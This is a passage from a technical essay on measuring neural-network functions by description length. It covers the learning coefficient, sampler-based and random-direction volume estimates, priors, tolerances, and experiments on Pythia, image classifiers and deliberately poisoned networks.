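Under the formula, the preferred solution can also change with the amount of data. Suppose one region of weight space has λ = 100 and another has λ = 200 but describes each example in 0.01 fewer bits. The first region gives a shorter total until n reaches about 174,000, and beyond that the more complex region gives a shorter one. The choice between 0 and 2x in the network with 81 weight settings changed in the same way when Alice had one more label to send. Watanabe calls such reversals phase transitions.

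### Symmetries and low-rank matrices

Each free direction that comes from a continuous symmetry lowers λ by 1/2, if K is quadratic in all the other directions. The rescalings of 1,024 ReLU units therefore lower λ by 512. With a million examples, the tolerance is about one in a million, so this saves 512 × log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 10,200 bits. The earlier estimate of 16,400 bits was higher because it assumed that Alice stores each weight in 16 bits.

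Finite symmetries do not affect λ. The 1,024! permutations of the same layer multiply the volume by a constant, so they shorten the description by 8,770 bits at every tolerance, whereas the reduction from rescaling grows by 512 bits each time the tolerance halves.

Varadarajan, More and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetries and Singularities*, calculate λ exactly for the query and key matrices of one attention head. Each matrix has D rows and k columns, and the network's predictions depend only on their product, a D by D matrix of rank at most k. The rank is the number of independent rows in the product. Invertible changes between the two matrices give k² free directions. If the target product has the full rank k,

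λ = (2Dk − k²)/2

When the target has a lower rank r, subtracting k² is wrong. Some columns of the two matrices are now unused, and Varadarajan and colleagues show that near zero their contribution to K behaves like the squared size of a product of two small matrices. This is a larger version of (ab)². The coefficient becomes

λ = r(2D − r)/2 + [(D − r)(k − r) − ⌊(k − r)²/4⌋]/2

where the brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. With D = k = 1 and r = 0, it gives 1/2, as it should for (ab)². For a head with D = 768 and k = 64, the 98,304 weights would give λ = 49,152 without any degeneracy.

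| Rank of the target | Half the number of curved directions | λ | λ log₂(1/ε) at ε = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 47,104 | 47,104 | 939,000 bits |
| 32 | 24,064 | 35,712 | 712,000 bits |
| 8 | 6,112 | 27,000 | 538,000 bits |
| 0 | 0 | 24,064 | 480,000 bits |

The second column is the estimate from counting the directions in which the Hessian has positive curvature. This estimate is far too low when the rank is low, because K also rises, though more slowly, in many of the directions where its curvature is zero.

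The symmetries of the attention head are the same for every target, yet λ falls from 47,104 to 24,064 as the rank drops. This degeneracy therefore favours some functions over others, unlike permutations. The low-rank formula applies at weight settings where the unused columns are exactly zero. Varadarajan and colleagues did not calculate λ at other settings with the same product, and they assume that the inputs are varied enough for any change in the product to affect the predictions. They have not yet compared the formula with estimates from a sampler.

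A low λ need not mean that a function is simple in any wider sense. Lau and colleagues construct a model with one weight w between 0 and 1,

f(x) = w⁸·f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)·f₂(x)

where f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. Near w = 0, K grows like w¹⁶, so λ is only 1/16 for the lookup table, compared with 1/2 for the identity function. If f₁ and f₂ differ by 1 on average, in squared terms, then at a tolerance of one in a million the lookup table takes 1.2 bits and the identity takes 13. Lau and colleagues regard the example as contrived, since the weights of a real network act more like source code than like a dial between two ready-made functions. It does show that λ measures how hard a function is for a particular architecture to represent.

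### Estimating the coefficient by noisy sampling

For most networks nobody can calculate λ exactly. Lau and colleagues instead estimate a local version of it, the exponent with which volume shrinks in a small region around one trained weight setting w\*. Their method uses a consequence of the volume law. Suppose the volume with K at most ε is proportional to ε^λ, and we draw weight settings at random, making each one less likely by a factor e^(−N·K). The average of K over these draws is then λ/N, so multiplying it by N gives λ. In a network without degeneracy, for instance, each of the d directions contributes 1/(2N) to the average, so λ is d/2.

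In the estimator, N is n/ln n for n training examples, and K is the increase in training loss:

estimated λ = (n/ln n) × (average loss of the sampled settings − loss at w\*)

With a million examples, N is about 72,400, so an average increase of 0.001 would give an estimate of 72.

The samples come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which starts at w\* and repeatedly takes a small step. Each step combines a move that lowers the loss on a random batch of examples, a pull back towards w\*, and random noise. The noise pushes the weights out along directions where the loss hardly rises, and the pull keeps them near w\*. After a warm-up period, the procedure averages the losses at the points it visits.

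Lau and colleagues describe several ways in which this can go wrong:

- If the steps are too small or too few, the sampler does not explore the region and the estimate is too low.
- If the steps are too large, the estimate is too high, or the weights grow until the program fails.
- If the sampler finds a region with a lower loss than w\*, the estimate can be negative.
- If the pull towards w\* is too strong, the estimate reflects the pull instead of the loss.

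They tested the method on deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices with no nonlinearity in between. These networks can compute only linear functions, but their weight spaces are highly degenerate, and Miki Aoyagi has derived their learning coefficients exactly. The estimates were close to the theoretical values in networks with up to 100 million weights.

Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, point out a gap in this test. Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest λ among all the settings that compute the target, so it is only a lower limit for a randomly chosen one. Hitchcock and Hoogland constructed settings whose local λ they knew exactly and compared five samplers on them. Every sampler was accurate on average at some step size, but with plain Langevin dynamics a significant fraction of the runs diverged at those step sizes. Two versions that adapt the step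 for each weight were accurate over a wider range. The plain version underestimated λ at the most degenerate settings, and the adaptive versions overestimated it at the less degenerate ones.

There is no proof that any of these samplers works here. The standard guarantees require the gradient of the loss to grow at most linearly with distance from the minimum. In a deep linear network with N layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N, so with two or more layers the gradient grows faster than that. Hitchcock and Hoogland call the success of local sampling an open theoretical problem. They also tried the samplers on attention heads in a small language model, where the true λ is unknown. The plain version could give plausible but wrong estimates without warning, while one adaptive version failed visibly when its steps were too large.

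### Rounding the weights of language models

Volume also limits how coarsely Alice can round a network's weights. Urdshals and colleagues give an informal argument for this. If she rounds d weights to a grid of spacing h, each grid cell has volume h^d. To keep the loss within ε, a cell should be no larger than the region of acceptable settings, so h^d is at most about ε^λ. The number of bits per weight is log₂(1/h), which gives

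bits per weight ≈ (λ/d)·log₂(1/ε)

A cell with the same volume as the region may not fit inside it. Suppose K = a² and the weight b is free. With λ = 1/2 and d = 2, the formula gives 5 bits per weight at ε = 2⁻²⁰. But a needs a spacing of about 2⁻¹⁰, so if b has to use the same grid, each weight takes 10 bits. The formula describes a code that gives 10 bits to a and none to b, which ordinary rounding does not do.

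Urdshals and colleagues tested the relationship on Pythia, a family of language models with saved copies, or checkpoints, from many points in training. The models they used had 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. For each checkpoint, they rounded every weight to the nearest of a set of evenly spaced values between −M and M, choosing M to minimize the rounded model's loss. They then looked for the smallest number of values that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. They chose this tolerance because the loss curves bend sharply near it, and they report similar patterns at other tolerances.

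The critical number of values rose with the estimated λ. Over a large part of training the relationship was close to a straight line, and the linear fits had an R² of at least 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The fits leave out some of the data:

- Urdshals and colleagues used only checkpoints from training steps 2,000 to 90,000, because the original training runs appeared unstable after that.
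- They dropped step 90,000 as well for the two models with 14 and 70 million weights, because the rounding procedure failed there.
- They left further checkpoints out of the linear fits, where the relationship was no longer straight.

Other ways of compressing the models gave weaker results. With weight matrices replaced by products of smaller ones, compressibility mostly followed λ but levelled off late in training for the largest model. Adding noise in proportion to each weight gave the expected pattern, while adding the same amount of noise to every weight gave a more complicated one. Removing attention heads gave curves so uneven that they were not compared with λ.

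The experiment supports the claim that, within one model's training run, checkpoints with a higher estimated λ are harder to round, but it is weaker evidence for the formula. Both λ and the critical number of values rise steadily during training, and plotting the critical number against the training step gives a similar curve. Anything else that grows during training might fit as well. The formula also makes the number of bits linear in λ, so the number of values should grow exponentially with λ, but the straight lines are for the number of values itself. Linear and exponential growth are hard to tell apart over a narrow range.

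A bigger problem is that the estimates are only in the hundreds for models with millions or billions of weights, which Urdshals and colleagues themselves call unrealistic. If λ were 300 in the model with 14 million weights, the formula would give 0.00002 bits per weight at a tolerance of 0.5, whereas even a grid with three values takes 1.6 bits per weight.

The sampler's settings probably contribute to this. In theory N should be n/ln n, but Urdshals and colleagues found that sampling was unstable at that setting and used N = 30. An estimate of 100 then means that the sampled networks' loss was on average 3.3 higher than the trained network's, far above the tolerance of 0.5 in the rounding experiment. The estimates are therefore not a usable count of bits, but they can still rank the checkpoints of one model if the distortion is similar throughout training.

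### What the exponent leaves out

The learning coefficient λ is the rate at which the code grows as the tolerance shrinks. The code's length at a particular tolerance also depends on the constant c. Lau and colleagues treat c as less significant than λ, which is correct in the limit of very small tolerances. In a large network, the tolerance may have to be extremely small before this holds.

Consider a weight that affects the loss only slightly, with K = 0.0001·w² for w between −1 and 1. At any tolerance of 0.0001 or more, every value of w is acceptable and the weight takes no bits. It still adds 1/2 to λ, the same as a weight with a large effect. Now compare two functions in a network with 1,000 weights:

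- Function f depends strongly on 100 weights (K = w² for each) and weakly on the other 900 (K = 0.0001·w²). Its λ is 500.
- Function g depends strongly on 300 weights and not at all on the other 700. Its λ is 150.

To keep the arithmetic simple, let each weight separately raise the loss by at most ε.

| Tolerance ε | Bits for f | Bits for g |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 332 | 997 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 664 | 1,993 |
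| 10⁻⁶ | 3,986 | 2,990 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 7,308 | 3,986 |

The function with the higher learning coefficient has the shorter code at tolerances ε above about 7 × 10⁻⁶. For f, the constant c subtracts 5,979 bits from λ log₂(1/ε). At ε = 10⁻², this gives an impossible code length of −2,657 bits because the volume law does not yet apply at that tolerance.

Trained networks often have many directions with very small but non-zero curvature, so the same thing could happen to them. An estimate from the noisy sampler reflects the shape of the loss at the distance from w\* that the sampler reaches, rather than the exact limit. That distance depends on N and the strength of the pull. The estimate therefore cannot replace a direct estimate of the volume at the tolerance Alice and Bob intend to use.

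## The choice of prior, tolerance and region

Before Alice and Bob can give a function a length in bits, they have to agree on a prior, a tolerance, and whether to count every equivalent weight setting or only those near one trained network. These choices can change the function's length by thousands of bits, so it matters whether anything forces a particular choice.

### Sharp and flat copies of one function

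*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) makes the best-known objection to measuring functions by flatness or volume. Rescaling a ReLU unit leaves the network's function, and so its error on new data, unchanged, but it can greatly change the shape of the loss around the weights.

Suppose a single unit a·max(0, bx) has to compute max(0, x), and K = (ab − 1)² measures its error. The settings (a, b) = (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) both compute the function exactly, but the second derivative of K in the steepest direction is 4 at the first and about 20,000 at the second. Increasing a while keeping ab = 1 makes this curvature arbitrarily large. Dinh and colleagues prove that in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, every minimum with nonzero curvature has equivalent settings whose largest curvature exceeds any given limit. Curvature therefore depends on the weight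 setting, not just on the function it computes.

Volume has a similar problem if nothing limits the size of the weights. If the slope ab must lie within δ of 1, then for each positive a, b must lie in an interval of width 2δ/a. Between a = 1 and a = 10, the acceptable settings cover an area of about 4.6δ. Each further factor of ten in a adds the same area, so the total is infinite. Dinh and colleagues prove that the region has infinite volume around every minimum of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network, as long as neither layer's weights are all zero, so by this measure all such minima are equally flat.

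A volume can also be infinite because the data leave some weights unconstrained. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, measured a small network on images of handwritten digits. Several pixels were never used in their test images, so the weights attached to them could take any value without changing the network's outputs on these images.

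Neither problem affects the function probability P(f). Probabilities under a prior add up to 1, so no region can have infinite probability. P(f) includes every equivalent setting, such as (1, 1) and (100, 0.01), so moving from one to another cannot change it. If a and b come from normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the unit has a 1.3% probability of computing a function whose slope is within 0.1 of the right one. The minus-log volume is then 6.2 bits, whichever of the equivalent settings Alice's training reached.

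### What a Gaussian prior adds for large weights

Alice and Bob can make the volume finite by limiting the weights to a box or by using a Gaussian prior. For their Gaussian prior, Scherlis and Belrose use the distribution that initializes the weights. A weight that has no effect then adds nothing to the code length, because the probabilities of all its possible values add up to 1.

However, the Gaussian prior favours small weights. If the function requires a weight to lie in a narrow range z standard deviations from zero, specifying that weight takes about 0.72z² more bits than if the range were equally narrow but near zero, or 6.5 more bits at three standard deviations. Scherlis and Belrose derive a corresponding formula for bits-back coding. If Alice draws her weight setting uniformly from a region, the net length depends only on the region's volume and the average squared distance of its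 points from zero, measured in standard deviations. A function that needs large weights can therefore have a long code even if the region around it is wide.

The scale of the prior also affects the code length. Doubling the standard deviation shortens the code for a weight two old standard deviations from zero by 1.2 bits, and lengthens the code for a weight near zero by 1 bit. If a million weights are typically two old standard deviations from zero, Alice can announce the wider prior in a few bits and save more than a million.

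The starting distribution is a reasonable default prior because it is part of how engineers build the network. But if two engineers train the same architecture to the same function from different starting distributions, the function will have two different description lengths, and none of its properties determine which one to use.

### New coordinates for the same weights

Dinh and colleagues also consider changing the coordinates that describe the weights. For example, weight normalisation, a common training technique, replaces the list w of a unit's incoming weights with a length s and a direction v, so that w = s·v/‖v‖, where ‖v‖ is the length of v. The network can still compute every function it could before, but a suitable change of coordinates can make a sharp minimum flat or a flat one sharp.

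Changing the coordinates changes the description length only if Alice and Bob also change the prior. Suppose a unit has ten incoming weights, and the prior is uniform over all weight vectors w of length at most 1. A vector of length at most 1/2 has probability (1/2)¹⁰, which takes 10 bits. Now suppose they describe w by its length s and its direction. If they convert the same prior to these coordinates, s has probability density 10s⁹, because a ten-dimensional ball has far more volume near its surface than near its centre. The event s ≤ 1/2 still takes 10 bits. If they instead choose a new prior that is uniform over s, the event has probability 1/2 and takes 1 bit.

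For two parameters, the physicist Balasubramanian, in *A Geometric Formulation of Occam's Razor For Inference of Parametric Distributions*, makes the same point with polar coordinates. A small area dx·dy becomes r·dr·dφ. Someone who had started with r and φ would naturally have used dr·dφ and got a different answer. In general, if θ = g(η) gives the old weights in terms of the new ones, the carried-along density is

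p(g(η)) × |det g′(η)|

where the determinant measures how much g stretches a small volume.

This answers the objection about coordinates for any quantity that Alice calculates from a fixed prior. Dinh and colleagues note that relative entropy does not depend on the parametrization, whereas flatness does. Rewriting the weights of a finished network cannot change the length of its function's code. However, starting to draw the lengths and directions of weight vectors separately changes the prior, and with it the code length of every function. Balasubramanian acknowledges that one could regard a choice of parametrization as an implicit choice of prior, but he thinks that people who call all parameters equally likely usually mean something else.

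### Counting distinguishable functions

On his account, they mean that all the distributions a model can produce are equally likely. A uniform prior over parameters does not make them so, because whether a prior on a continuous quantity is uniform depends on how that quantity is parameterized. Lecture slides from CWI, the Dutch research institute for mathematics and computer science, give the example of a coin, which can be described by its probability of heads or by a number θ whose square is that probability. A uniform prior on one is not uniform on the other.

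In *Statistical Inference, Occam's Razor and Statistical Mechanics on The Space of Probability*, Balasubramanian builds a prior that does not depend on such choices. Suppose Bob sees N examples from one of two distributions and has to guess which one. If the relative entropy between the distributions is below some constant divided by N, he will often guess wrong, so the paper treats them as the same distribution. The parameter settings he cannot tell apart from a setting θ fill an ellipsoid around it, with volume proportional to 1/√(det J(θ)). J is the Fisher information, the matrix of second derivatives of the relative entropy as the parameters move away from θ.

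Balasubramanian covers the parameter space with these ellipsoids and gives each one the same probability. As N grows, this yields a density proportional to √(det J(θ)), the Jeffreys prior. The table compares it with the two uniform priors for the coin.

| Prior | Bits for a heads probability of 0 to 1% | Bits for a heads probability of 50 to 51% |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform in the probability | 6.64 | 6.64 |
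| Uniform in its square root | 3.32 | 7.15 |
| Jeffreys | 3.97 | 7.30 |

The Jeffreys row is the same whichever parameter the statistician uses. Coins near 0% take fewer bits than coins near 50% because a small change in the probability is easier to detect near 0%, so the first interval contains more distinguishable coins.

This approach reverses the effect of flatness. In a flat part of weight space, the ellipsoids are large, few of them fit, and the region gets little probability. Every distinguishable distribution has nearly the same code length. With d parameters and enough data from a distribution that the model can represent, Balasubramanian's expansion puts that length at about

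(d/2)·log₂(N/2π) + log₂ V

where V is the integral of √(det J) over all parameters. For the coin V is π, so with 1,000 tosses the length is 5.3 bits, which corresponds to about 40 distinguishable coins. In the network with 81 weight settings, the counterpart is the code that treats the five functions as equally likely.

The argument for this code is that Bob cares about functions, and the number of ways an architecture can produce one is an accident of its design. On this view, the function 0 should not get a shorter description than 2x just because a network has 33 ways to compute it. Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt (2000), in *Counting probability distributions*, likewise formulate the complexity of a model through the geometry of the space of distributions. But independence of coordinates does not force the Jeffreys prior either. Balasubramanian points out that many other priors are also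 independent of coordinates, since one can start from a different distance between distributions. He bases his own choice on the guessing argument.

The formula also assumes that the Fisher information is positive definite at the best fit, meaning that every small change in the parameters changes the distribution. ReLU networks violate this assumption because rescaling a unit doesn't change the function. As a result, det J is zero at every weight setting and the prior is zero divided by zero. Alice can remove the rescalings by fixing one weight per unit, but other degeneracies remain at particular weight settings.

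Take a single tanh unit, a·tanh(bx), as an example. The Jeffreys prior is proportional to √(det J), which shrinks in proportion to |a|·|b|³ near the function 0, where a and b are both small. If this proportionality holds for all a and b between −1 and 1, and K = (ab)², then at a tolerance of 2⁻²⁰ the function 0 takes 19 bits, compared with 7 under the uniform prior. Its learning coefficient rises from 1/2 to 1, the value without degeneracy. The Jeffreys prior is smallest where many weight settings compute nearly the same function, so it cancels the shorter description length that the uniform prior gives such functions.

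Urdshals and colleagues reject this kind of uniformity for their two-part code and give shorter codewords to distributions that occupy more of weight space. They consider these distributions simpler according to the model's own bias. A sender needs less precision to specify them with that model.

Balasubramanian's code is meant for choosing between families of models, such as a Gaussian and a sum of fifty exponentials, and it measures how many distributions each family contains. Because it gives all the functions of one network about the same length, it cannot show that one learned function is simpler than another. Minus-log volume can, but only relative to the architecture, and Urdshals and colleagues' reply does not show that the architecture's bias is the right standard. By the Kraft inequality, neither code can be shorter than the other for every function. Volume gives the shorter code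 on average if the functions people want to describe are mostly ones that random weights often produce, which has to be tested by experiment.

### Average and worst-case tolerance

Alice and Bob also have to decide what "almost the same function" means. The volume law uses an average over a distribution of inputs. *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) requires agreement on every input.

The minus-log volume can depend on whether the tolerance applies to the average error or to the error on each input. For example, a network with two weights, a and b, receives input A in 9,999 cases out of 10,000 and input B otherwise. It outputs a for A and b for B, and the target is 0 for both. The prior on each weight is uniform between −1 and 1. If the average squared error may be at most 0.0001, a has to be within about 0.01 of zero, but b can take nearly any value, and the minus-log volume is 7.0 bits. If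 the squared error may be at most 0.0001 on each input, b must also be within 0.01 of zero, and the minus-log volume is 13.3 bits. The 7.0 bits therefore leave out nearly all the information about what the network does with the rare input.

Bushnaq needs the stricter tolerance to prove a guarantee that covers unfamiliar inputs. His learner starts with a uniform prior over a box of weights, predicts a series of yes-or-no labels, and updates by Bayes' rule after each one. Let w\* be any weight setting in the box. C is the minus-log volume of the settings whose log-probabilities (in base 2) differ from those of w\* by at most ε, for every possible input and label. Over N labels, the learner's total expected error in bits is at most

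C + Nε + the total for w\*

The proof has three steps:

1. The probability the learner assigns to the whole series of labels is the average, over the prior, of the probabilities that individual weight settings assign to it.
2. Leaving out every setting that is not within tolerance of w\* can only lower this average. The remaining settings have a total prior probability of 2^(−C).
3. Each of them gives the series at least 2^(−Nε) times the probability that w\* gives it. The learner's probability is therefore at least 2^(−C − Nε) times that of w\*, and taking minus the logarithm gives the bound.

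If C is 500 bits at ε = 0.001, the learner does at most 510 bits worse than w\* over 10,000 labels, or about 0.05 bits per label. With a million labels, the Nε term alone would be 1,000 bits, so a smaller tolerance would probably give a better bound.

The proof doesn't require the inputs to come from one distribution. A classifier could learn from pictures of animals outdoors and then be tested on pictures taken indoors. With an average tolerance, the proof would fail at the third step, because a setting could match w\* on all the outdoor pictures and differ from it on the indoor ones. But the bound is for a Bayesian learner, and it is useful only if some w\* predicts the indoor labels well and has a reasonably large volume.

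A weakness of the worst case is that it depends on which inputs are allowed. For the function wx, if x can be any real number, any change in w changes the output by more than the tolerance at some x, so the volume is zero and the code is infinitely long. Bushnaq suggests leaving out inputs the network will never receive, such as images above a certain brightness, which can shorten the code. Alice and Bob therefore have to name a set of inputs for the worst case, just as they name a distribution for the average.

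They must also choose what to compare the outputs with. The loss compares them with the correct labels, while Bushnaq compares them with the outputs of w\*. Scherlis and Belrose consider both options and mostly use the second, measuring the average relative entropy from the trained network's outputs on a dataset. Two classifiers can mislabel different 1% portions of a dataset and still have the same loss. A region defined by loss would include both, so its volume gives the length of a message specifying only that the network has about this loss. To describe the particular function Alice has trained, they need a tolerance on how far the outputs differ from those of w\*.

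The size of ε also depends on the purpose. In Urdshals and colleagues' code, for example, the same function needs a longer description when Alice has more examples to send.

### One region or all of them

Even with a fixed prior and tolerance, the equivalent settings may lie in many separate places. Scherlis and Belrose measure a local volume, which contains the settings that can be reached from the trained network along a straight line that stays within the tolerance. Bushnaq counts acceptable settings anywhere in weight space, as do Urdshals and colleagues in their theoretical code.

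The local region depends on where the trained network's weights are, so Dinh and colleagues' rescaling argument applies to it after all. In the unit a·max(0, bx), the settings (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) compute exactly the same function. With the slope kept within 0.1 of 1 and Gaussian priors on both weights, the local region around (1, 1) has a description length of about 6.5 bits, close to the 6.2 bits for the whole function. The local region around (100, 0.01) has a description length of more than 1,400 bits, because every point reachable from there by a straight line that stays within the tolerance has a above 44.

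Rescaling can change the local volume when it is measured without a prior, although Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, give an example in which it does not, and suggest that this volume may be more robust than other measures of flatness. Dinh and colleagues show that multiplying n₁ weights by α and dividing n₂ weights by α changes volumes by a factor of α^(n₁−n₂), so the volume stays the same only if both groups contain equally many weights. If a unit has ten incoming weights and one outgoing weight, doubling the incoming weights and halving the outgoing one makes the region 2⁹ times as large, which shortens the local code by 9 bits.

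Straight lines from one setting can also miss other settings in the same connected region. In the cross-shaped region for K = (ab)², a straight line from the centre to any setting stays inside the region, but a line from far out on one arm to the end of the other arm leaves it.

Fan and colleagues accept that the local measure always underestimates the true volume, but argue that it may be more meaningful, because the true volume may be infinite and networks in one connected region of low training loss can perform very differently on test data. A prior makes the volume finite. The differences in performance come from defining the region by training loss, since settings that agree with Alice's network on all the relevant inputs also perform alike on them. These arguments therefore give no reason to prefer the local volume for describing a function, though they may be good reasons to prefer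 it when studying training.

The local volume corresponds to a real code. If Alice uses bits-back coding and samples from the prior only within the local region, her net message length is minus the logarithm of that region's prior probability. From her message, Bob learns the function and also which part of weight space her network came from, which he doesn't need. The total volume gives a shorter code because it doesn't include that location. Once the prior and tolerance are fixed, the total volume depends only on the function, unlike the local volume.

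Some of the difference is easy to calculate. Alice can subtract the known saving for permuted copies if all the units in a layer are distinct and the copies lie outside the local region. Settings that compute nearly the same function in an unrelated way are harder to include. The uniqueness theorem for tanh networks rules out such settings only if the outputs agree exactly and no unit is spare. Fan and colleagues point out that many small regions can have a large total volume, and a measurement around one trained network doesn't show how many other regions there are.

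## Estimating the volume of a trained network

Even the region around a single trained network is hard to measure. Random draws from the prior would almost never land in it, and a grid over millions of weights would need too many points. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, start at the trained weights and measure the distance in random directions to where the loss gets too high. Scherlis and Belrose turned this method into an estimate of minus-log volume.

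### Radii in random directions

If r is the distance from a point inside a flat region to the region's edge in a given direction, the region's area is π times the average of r² over all directions. In n dimensions, the volume is ω times the average of rⁿ, where ω is the volume of a ball of radius 1. The formula works only for star-shaped regions, in which the straight line from the point where r is measured to any other point in the region stays inside it.

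For a network with n weights, the procedure is:

1. Draw a random direction in weight space, with all directions equally likely.
2. Move the weights in that direction, and use a binary search to find the distance r at which the network's behaviour leaves the tolerance.
3. Raise r to the power n.
4. Repeat this for many directions, average the results, and multiply by ω.

Each step of the binary search runs the network on a whole dataset. Fan and colleagues, who used the method in 2025, needed 50,000 passes over the data to measure 500 directions.

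Huang and colleagues count a network as inside the region if its training loss is below 0.1. Scherlis and Belrose use the relative entropy from the trained network's outputs, with a limit of 0.01 nats. A nat is the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits. They also replace rⁿ with the prior probability along the line from the trained weights to the region's edge. This probability is finite even in a direction with no edge.

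### Why nearly every sample is too small

An ellipse that extends 1 unit from its centre along the short axis and 100 units along the long axis has area 100π, so the average of r² over all directions is 100, where r is the distance from the centre to the edge. At 45 degrees to the long axis, r² is only about 2, and it is smaller closer to the short axis, so half of all random directions give about 2 or less. Only about 6% give 100 or more. The average is 100 because a few directions lie almost along the long axis, where r² is in the thousands.

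In high dimensions, nobody ever draws one of these lucky directions. Suppose a region has 1,000 axes, half with a half-width of 1 and half with a half-width of 100. A random direction has a small component along every axis, and its radius satisfies

1/r² ≈ the average of 1/R² over all the half-widths R

This makes r² the harmonic mean of the squared half-widths, which depends mostly on the smallest ones, and here r is about 1.41. The volume depends on the product of the half-widths, and therefore on their geometric mean, which is 10. A typical sample underestimates the volume by a factor of 7.07¹⁰⁰⁰, which adds about 2,820 bits to the description length. The samples vary by only about 32 bits around this wrong value, so they agree closely, and no feasible number of them would reveal the error.

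Errors in the estimate are almost always underestimates. The expected value of the average over directions is the true volume, so Markov's inequality makes a large overestimate very unlikely. Scherlis and Belrose therefore treat their estimate as a lower bound on the local volume, which makes its minus-logarithm an upper bound on the description length. An overestimate by 100 orders of magnitude is practically impossible, and even that would be negligible for a volume with millions of zeros after the decimal point.

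### Stretching the directions

We can estimate the volume much better if we know the region's rough shape. In the ellipse, multiplying distances along the short axis by 10 and dividing those along the long axis by 10 leaves the area unchanged but produces a circle of radius 10, so every direction gives the correct value of 100. Scherlis and Belrose do the same in weight space with a matrix called a preconditioner. It makes the long directions more likely to be sampled, and a correction factor keeps the average right.

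If the region is an ellipsoid, the ideal preconditioner comes from the Hessian, because the half-width along an axis is inversely proportional to the square root of the curvature. But the Hessian of a network with a million weights has a trillion entries. A smaller preconditioner uses only one stretching factor per weight. These factors can come from Adam, a common training algorithm that keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient, known as its second moment. A weight with large squared gradients usually has a strong effect on the loss, so the region should be narrow in its direction.

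Scherlis and Belrose compared several preconditioners on a network with 4,810 weights that classifies handwritten digits, using 3,000 directions for each. Because the estimate is a lower bound, the largest result is the most accurate:

- The full Hessian gave almost the same result as no preconditioner. Scherlis and Belrose found this surprising and suggest that the flattest directions at the trained weights may not line up with the longest directions of the region.
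- The diagonal of the Hessian, a fast approximation to it, and Adam's second moments all gave much larger volumes, close to each other.
- Adam's running average of the gradient itself, without squaring, gave a result in between.

The combined estimate was almost equal to the largest single sample, so one direction out of 3,000 determined the result.

On the larger networks, Scherlis and Belrose used only Adam's second moments, which again raised the estimates. The stretched estimates were several standard deviations above most of the unstretched samples, so drawing more unstretched samples would not have achieved the same result. In one network, a single lucky unstretched sample came close to the stretched estimates and dominated the average. A preconditioner could suit one network better than another and distort a comparison between them, so Scherlis and Belrose also report the unstretched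 estimates.

### Clean and poisoned networks

If minus-log volume measures how much a network has learned, a network that has memorised arbitrary answers should have a small volume. Huang and colleagues produced such networks by poisoning, which adds a term to the loss that rewards wrong answers on a second set of images. They trained until the network fitted the original examples and failed on the second set.

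A normally trained network and a poisoned one both labelled every training photograph of house numbers correctly, but the normal network labelled 97.1% of new images correctly and the poisoned one 28.2%. The normal networks had volumes at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger than the poisoned ones, so their description lengths were shorter by at least about 33,000 bits.

Scherlis and Belrose repeated the comparison on a ConvNeXt, an image classifier with 3.4 million weights, using CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. They measured behaviour on 1,024 images that neither network had trained on. The poisoned network ended with the smaller volume, with or without stretching, although its volume was larger for much of training. It fell below the normal network's volume at around 30,000 steps, when the poisoned network's losses on the poisoned images and on ordinary test images began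 to diverge strongly. Scherlis and Belrose explain that poisoning first slows learning, which keeps the volume large, and that the network later overfits.

They got the same final ranking with ordinary training images, on which the two networks perform almost identically. The estimate can therefore reveal a difference that accuracy on those images does not.

Fan and colleagues confirmed on two image datasets that poisoning shrinks the region. Mislabelled examples amounting to about 3% of the training set usually made a noticeable difference. But they also found that a small region need not mean poor performance. When they measured the regions in which the loss on 60 handwritten digits stays low, networks trained on all 60,000 digits had smaller regions than networks trained on only those 60. Yet for one architecture, training on the full dataset gave 97.7% accuracy on new digits, compared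 with 67.5% for training on 60.

Description length can account for both results, because a network that has stored wrong answers and a network that has learned a lot about digits both contain more information than one trained on 60 examples. Scherlis and Belrose found the same effect in Pythia 31M, a small language model. Its local volume fell quickly at the start of training and then declined smoothly.

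These comparisons depend on the ranking of the volumes, not their absolute size. Fan and colleagues observed the same trends with as few as 50 directions, even though the absolute estimates almost always grow with the number of directions.

### A slope of n/2

Scherlis and Belrose also measured how fast the volume shrinks as the tolerance decreases. The slope of log-volume against log-tolerance corresponds to the learning coefficient λ, which is n/2 for a network of n weights without degeneracy. They found slopes consistent with n/2 for Pythia, and for the ConvNeXt at tolerances between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻² nats. For Pythia 31M, a slope of n/2 would mean a learning coefficient of about 15.5 million, whereas noisy sampling gives learning coefficients in the hundreds for models of this family.

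One possible explanation they offer is that relative entropy has fewer flat directions than training loss does. Another is that the Gaussian prior limits the volume along flat directions. But a finite prior does not by itself remove degeneracy. In the earlier example with K = a² and a free weight b, the prior confined b to between −1 and 1, and λ was still 1/2 instead of 1.

Relative entropy cannot fully explain the slope in Pythia either. Scherlis and Belrose measured Pythia's behaviour on 10,926 tokens (words and word fragments). Its vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, each with its own input weights. The input weights of tokens missing from the test text don't affect the outputs on that text, so the true slope must be below n/2.

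The method of random directions could produce this slope on its own. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 weights are free and K is the sum of the squares of the other 500, so the true λ is 250. A random direction changes both halves by about the same amount, so K reaches the tolerance ε at a radius r where r²/2 = ε. The volume estimate scales as r¹⁰⁰⁰, which is proportional to ε⁵⁰⁰. A typical sample therefore gives a slope of 500, or n/2, even though half of the weights are free. The degeneracy would show up only in a direction that happened to leave the sensitive weights almost unchanged.

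Numerical precision becomes a problem at very small tolerances. At a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ nats, the volume of the poisoned ConvNeXt appears to drop abruptly, and Scherlis and Belrose traced the drop to a binary search that no longer converges.

### One in 10^(360 million)

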